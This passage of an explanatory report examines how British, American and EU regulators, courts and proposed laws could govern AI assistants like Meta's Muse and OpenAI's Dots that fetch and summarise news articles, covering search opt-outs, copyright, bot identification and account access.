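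Google must not rank a publisher lower in its ordinary search results for opting out. Stan (2026) reports in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that Google will offer the controls worldwide. Publishers will be able to set the grounding control for their whole site, one section or a single page. For example, a newspaper could let Google's AI use its weather reports but withhold an investigation.

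Google must also credit publishers clearly in AI search results and give readers a way to reach the original. It must report how often its AI search features show a publisher's work and how often people click. Google must supply click figures for UK users from 3 December, according to Dobler (2026) in *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*. That is also the general deadline for complying with the rule, though Google has three more months to build the page-level control, according to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026).

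Several publishers wanted separate controls for AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. They feared that a publisher who needed to appear in one would otherwise have to accept the other. In its final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA found no convincing case for finer controls or a special complaints process for faulty attribution. Google may also combine the click figures for its AI features, which would make it hard for a newspaper to tell which feature sends it readers.

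The rule doesn't require Google to pay anyone. The CMA expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers' negotiating position, and has promised further work on "a fair exchange of value" if needed. The effect depends on how much Google needs their articles. Google would probably notice if every national newspaper opted out, but if a single local paper did, Google might just use the council's website instead.

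### Could the CMA do the same for Muse and Dots?

Under the rule, publishers can already stop Google from passing pages it collected for search to its Gemini assistant. The CMA left Gemini outside its designation of Google and promised to keep that decision under review, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The rule still applies because the CMA regulates what Google does with material it obtained through its power in search, even if Google uses the material in another product.

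The CMA can't impose such a rule on Meta or OpenAI today, because neither has strategic market status. The CMA (2026) says its board will consider its next proposals for designation in spring 2027. Muse itself would be a weak candidate, because it reached Britain in November and can hardly have entrenched power there yet. The CMA could instead look at Facebook and Instagram, and try to control what Meta does with articles it obtains from publishers that depend on those platforms. OpenAI has no equivalent older business, so the CMA would have to show that OpenAI had entrenched power, perhaps through ChatGPT.

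Any such rule would take a long time. The CMA began investigating Google's position in search in January 2025, and Google's main deadline came almost 23 months later. If the CMA opened a case on Meta in April 2027 and moved at the same speed, publishers would get their controls in early 2029.

The CMA can act faster under ordinary competition law, and is already doing so against Meta. The case concerns commercial terms that could let Meta reuse articles from the websites of publishers with Facebook or Instagram accounts, including in its AI features. Meta had already postponed a revision of these terms to 20 November after talks with the CMA. On 28 October it paused the revision altogether, pending a consultation with industry groups, so publishers no longer had to decide by 20 November.

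The CMA opened an investigation two days later anyway. *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’ content for AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta welcomed "the opportunity to explain our approach". The CMA is examining the existing terms as well as the planned ones, so the pause doesn't end the matter. The regulator must establish that Meta is dominant in some British market and then that the terms abuse that position. *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms* (CMA, 2026) schedules the first round of evidence-gathering to run until January 2027. The CMA could then drop the case or set out formal objections. While it investigates, it can also impose temporary measures to prevent serious damage.

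This is the British proceeding most likely to affect Muse's use of news. If Meta's terms permit it to use a newspaper's whole site in "products and services", Muse could plausibly be one of those products. A ruling against the terms would remove that permission. It wouldn't stop Muse from opening a public page for a user, and Meta may argue that it needs no permission to do so.

### A law against deceptive bots

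On 16 October 2026 the bosses of eight national newspapers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a law that would make bots identify themselves. The newspapers were *The Guardian*, *The Sun*, *The Times*, *The Daily Telegraph*, the *Daily Mail*, the *Financial Times*, the *Express* titles and the *Daily Record*. In their letter, quoted by Tobitt, the bosses complain that "unidentifiable bots are taking valuable content" and weakening the market for trusted information.

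The Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill would require any bot that visits a British website to declare who operates it, how to contact them and what the content will be used for, such as search indexing or AI training. Publishers could then block bots from companies that won't pay, which might persuade those companies to negotiate.

Dots might need to change little, because its cloud browser already signs its requests, though OpenAI would also have to declare the purpose of each visit. Muse might have to change more if it still visits websites without identifying itself, as it did in Kevin Gosschalk's test in September. Much would depend on how the law defined a bot. Meta could argue that a browser acting for one person is more like that person's phone than a crawler. If the law exempted such browsers for that reason, it would not cover the visits that matter most for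 news briefings.

Even a broad definition wouldn't cover newsletters in the user's inbox. If an assistant read a copy of an article on another site, it would identify itself only to that site.

Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP, introduced the bill in June with help from the News Media Association, which represents British news publishers. Its second reading, the first debate on a bill's general principles, was due on the day the letter appeared. Bills from individual MPs get little parliamentary time and rarely pass without the government's help. The letter asked Burnham for that help, which implies he had not yet given it. He could also introduce a similar bill of his own.

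### Does a summary copy the article?

Copyright protects the way a journalist expresses the facts, but not the facts themselves. If a newspaper reveals that a hospital has closed two wards, anyone may repeat that fact. An assistant that reproduces the paper's opening paragraph copies the journalist's expression, and one that closely rewrites the whole story, keeping its order and emphasis, may do so too.

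British courts ask whether someone has taken a substantial part of the author's own expression, and that part can be quite short. In the 2009 *Infopaq* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that 11 words from an article could be enough, and British judges followed it. They applied the test to Meltwater, a service rather like a news briefing, which monitored news sites for businesses and sent them reports containing headlines, opening words and short extracts. In 2011 the Court of Appeal held that Meltwater's customers needed a licence to receive the reports.

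Muse and Dots can avoid extracts by writing in their own words, so the Meltwater ruling doesn't settle whether their summaries infringe copyright. American judges have considered similar AI summaries, with mixed results. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein rejected a claim that ChatGPT's bullet-point summaries of articles from the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom, infringed copyright, because they differed too much from the originals in style and structure. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss a similar claim against Cohere, a Canadian AI company, by a group of publishers that included *The Guardian*, *The Atlantic* and Condé Nast, because some of Cohere's summaries followed the articles closely enough that a jury might find copying.

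The two decisions are compatible, since one concerned a bare list of facts and the other fuller paraphrases. Together they give AI companies a reason to keep summaries short and unlike the original. Doing so may reduce their legal risk but hurt readers, because the further a model moves from a journalist's wording, the more chances it has to change the meaning.

A summary may be lawful even if it copies from an article. In the United States, the company can argue fair use, which depends partly on whether the copy replaces the original in the market. Neither decision settled that question. British law has a narrower exception for reporting current events. The use must be fair and must normally acknowledge the source, so the company would have difficulty relying on the exception for a briefing that never names the newspaper.

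### Training on an article and fetching it for one reader

To train a model, an AI company copies millions of pages for its own purposes, before any user has asked for them. When the nurse's AI assistant opens an article about NHS pay, it copies one page because she wants to know what it contains. The law may treat these two kinds of copying differently, although a publisher could lose a reader either way.

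A later stage of the Meltwater dispute helps Meta and OpenAI. A computer has to make temporary copies of a web page to display it, and the publishers' licensing body argued that readers needed permission for those copies too. The UK Supreme Court disagreed in 2013, and the EU's Court of Justice confirmed its view the following year. Either company could argue that an assistant's copy is just as temporary and serves the same reader.

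A publisher could reply that the exception covers only copies with no independent economic significance, and that an assistant, unlike a browser that only displays the article, turns it into a new product that may replace a visit to the publisher's site. The argument would be stronger if the assistant kept the text in its memory or took it from a stored search index. No British court appears to have decided the point.

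Training raises a different difficulty because it usually happens abroad. Getty Images, the picture agency, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's alternative argument that the finished model was an unlawful copy, because the model didn't store Getty's pictures, but gave Getty permission to appeal. British newspapers would face the same difficulty over location with a model trained in America, and perhaps with an assistant whose virtual machine is there.

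In the United States, two California judges ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use in the specific cases before them, one against Anthropic and one against Meta. In the Meta case, Judge Vince Chhabria warned that training would often be unlawful if it flooded the market with competing works, but said the plaintiffs had failed to present evidence of this. Newspapers may be better placed to prove such harm because they can count lost visits and subscriptions. *The New York Times* is trying to prove it in its case against OpenAI and Microsoft. Judge Stein let the newspaper's main copyright claims proceed in April 2025, without deciding whether they were correct.

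British copyright law has an exception that lets people copy works for computer analysis without permission, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed extending it to commercial AI training unless the copyright owner opted out. Publishers, musicians and authors objected strongly, and in March 2026 the government announced that this was no longer its preferred option, but did not choose another. Commercial training in Britain therefore still needs a licence or another exception.

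A new exception for training wouldn't necessarily have covered the nurse's briefing. Parliament could allow companies to analyse articles to build a model without deciding whether the finished assistant may retrieve articles published later.

### Can a user let the assistant in after the website refuses?

A subscriber to *The Times* may think she can let Muse log in for her, but the newspaper may think the subscription covers only people. If the newspaper tells Meta to keep Muse out, a court would have to decide whether the subscriber's permission overrides that refusal.

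Amazon's case against Perplexity raises this question. Perplexity's browser, Comet, can shop on Amazon through a customer's account, and Amazon sued in November 2025 after asking Perplexity to stop. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a temporary order. She found that Amazon was likely to show that Comet had violated America's main anti-hacking law by entering accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. A federal appeals court lifted the order in August. This didn't decide the case, because the order only governed what happened before trial, but it left Amazon to rely on technical blocks, such as the one it now uses against Muse.

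An older case favours websites. Power Ventures ran a service that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, and its users let it into their Facebook accounts. In 2016 the same appeals court held that Power had broken the hacking law by continuing after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop, even though the users still consented. In 2022, however, the court found that the law probably didn't forbid the company hiQ from collecting LinkedIn profiles that anyone could see without logging in.

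These cases suggest that a publisher in the United States has a better claim over articles behind a login than over free ones. A robots.txt file adds little legal protection. In December 2025 Judge Stein rejected a claim by Ziff Davis, the owner of PCMag, that OpenAI had unlawfully got around an access control by ignoring the file. He compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't physically stop anyone.

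Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly access data on a computer without authority. That authority must come from someone entitled to control access, and a newspaper would argue that this means the newspaper, not the subscriber. Meta could answer that the subscriber is entitled to read the articles and is merely using a different tool to do so. The newspaper could also rely on its subscription terms, but it would then be accusing a paying reader of breaking a contract. If it closed the reader's account, it would stop Muse's access but lose the subscription income.

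### EU law and the launch dates

Publishers have more specific rights in the EU, where a 2019 law gives them control over commercial services' online use of their articles for two years after publication. The right doesn't cover links, very short extracts or an individual's private use. A person can therefore send an article to her sister, but Meta could have difficulty claiming the same exemption for a service it provides to millions of people. Britain agreed to the law as a member state but left the EU without adopting it.

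The EU also allows commercial companies to copy web pages for computer analysis unless the owner refuses in a machine-readable form. This rule can give a publisher's refusal legal force, which robots.txt lacks on its own in most disputes. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that supply large models to have a policy for respecting such refusals and to publish a summary of their training material. Because the summary covers only training material, a publisher such as *Le Monde* can't use it to find out which of its articles a dot reads on a given day.

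European courts and regulators are working on the same problems as British ones. In 2025 a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice how copyright applies when Google's chatbot summarises a publisher's articles. That December the European Commission began investigating whether Google uses publishers' work in its AI search features without paying them fairly or giving them a real chance to refuse.

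The launch dates don't suggest that these rules kept the assistants out of the EU. Dots reached individual subscribers just as late in the UK and Switzerland, which don't apply the EU's copyright directive or its AI Act. All three places have strict data protection laws, which are a more likely reason for the delay, although OpenAI also had to make dots cheaper to run before it could offer them widely.

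Meta launched Muse in the EU 13 days after Britain, a gap short enough to have an ordinary commercial explanation. It launched Muse in Australia a week before Britain, even though the Australian government had ruled out a copyright exception for AI training in October 2025. The Australian launch is better evidence that copyright didn't cause the EU delay.
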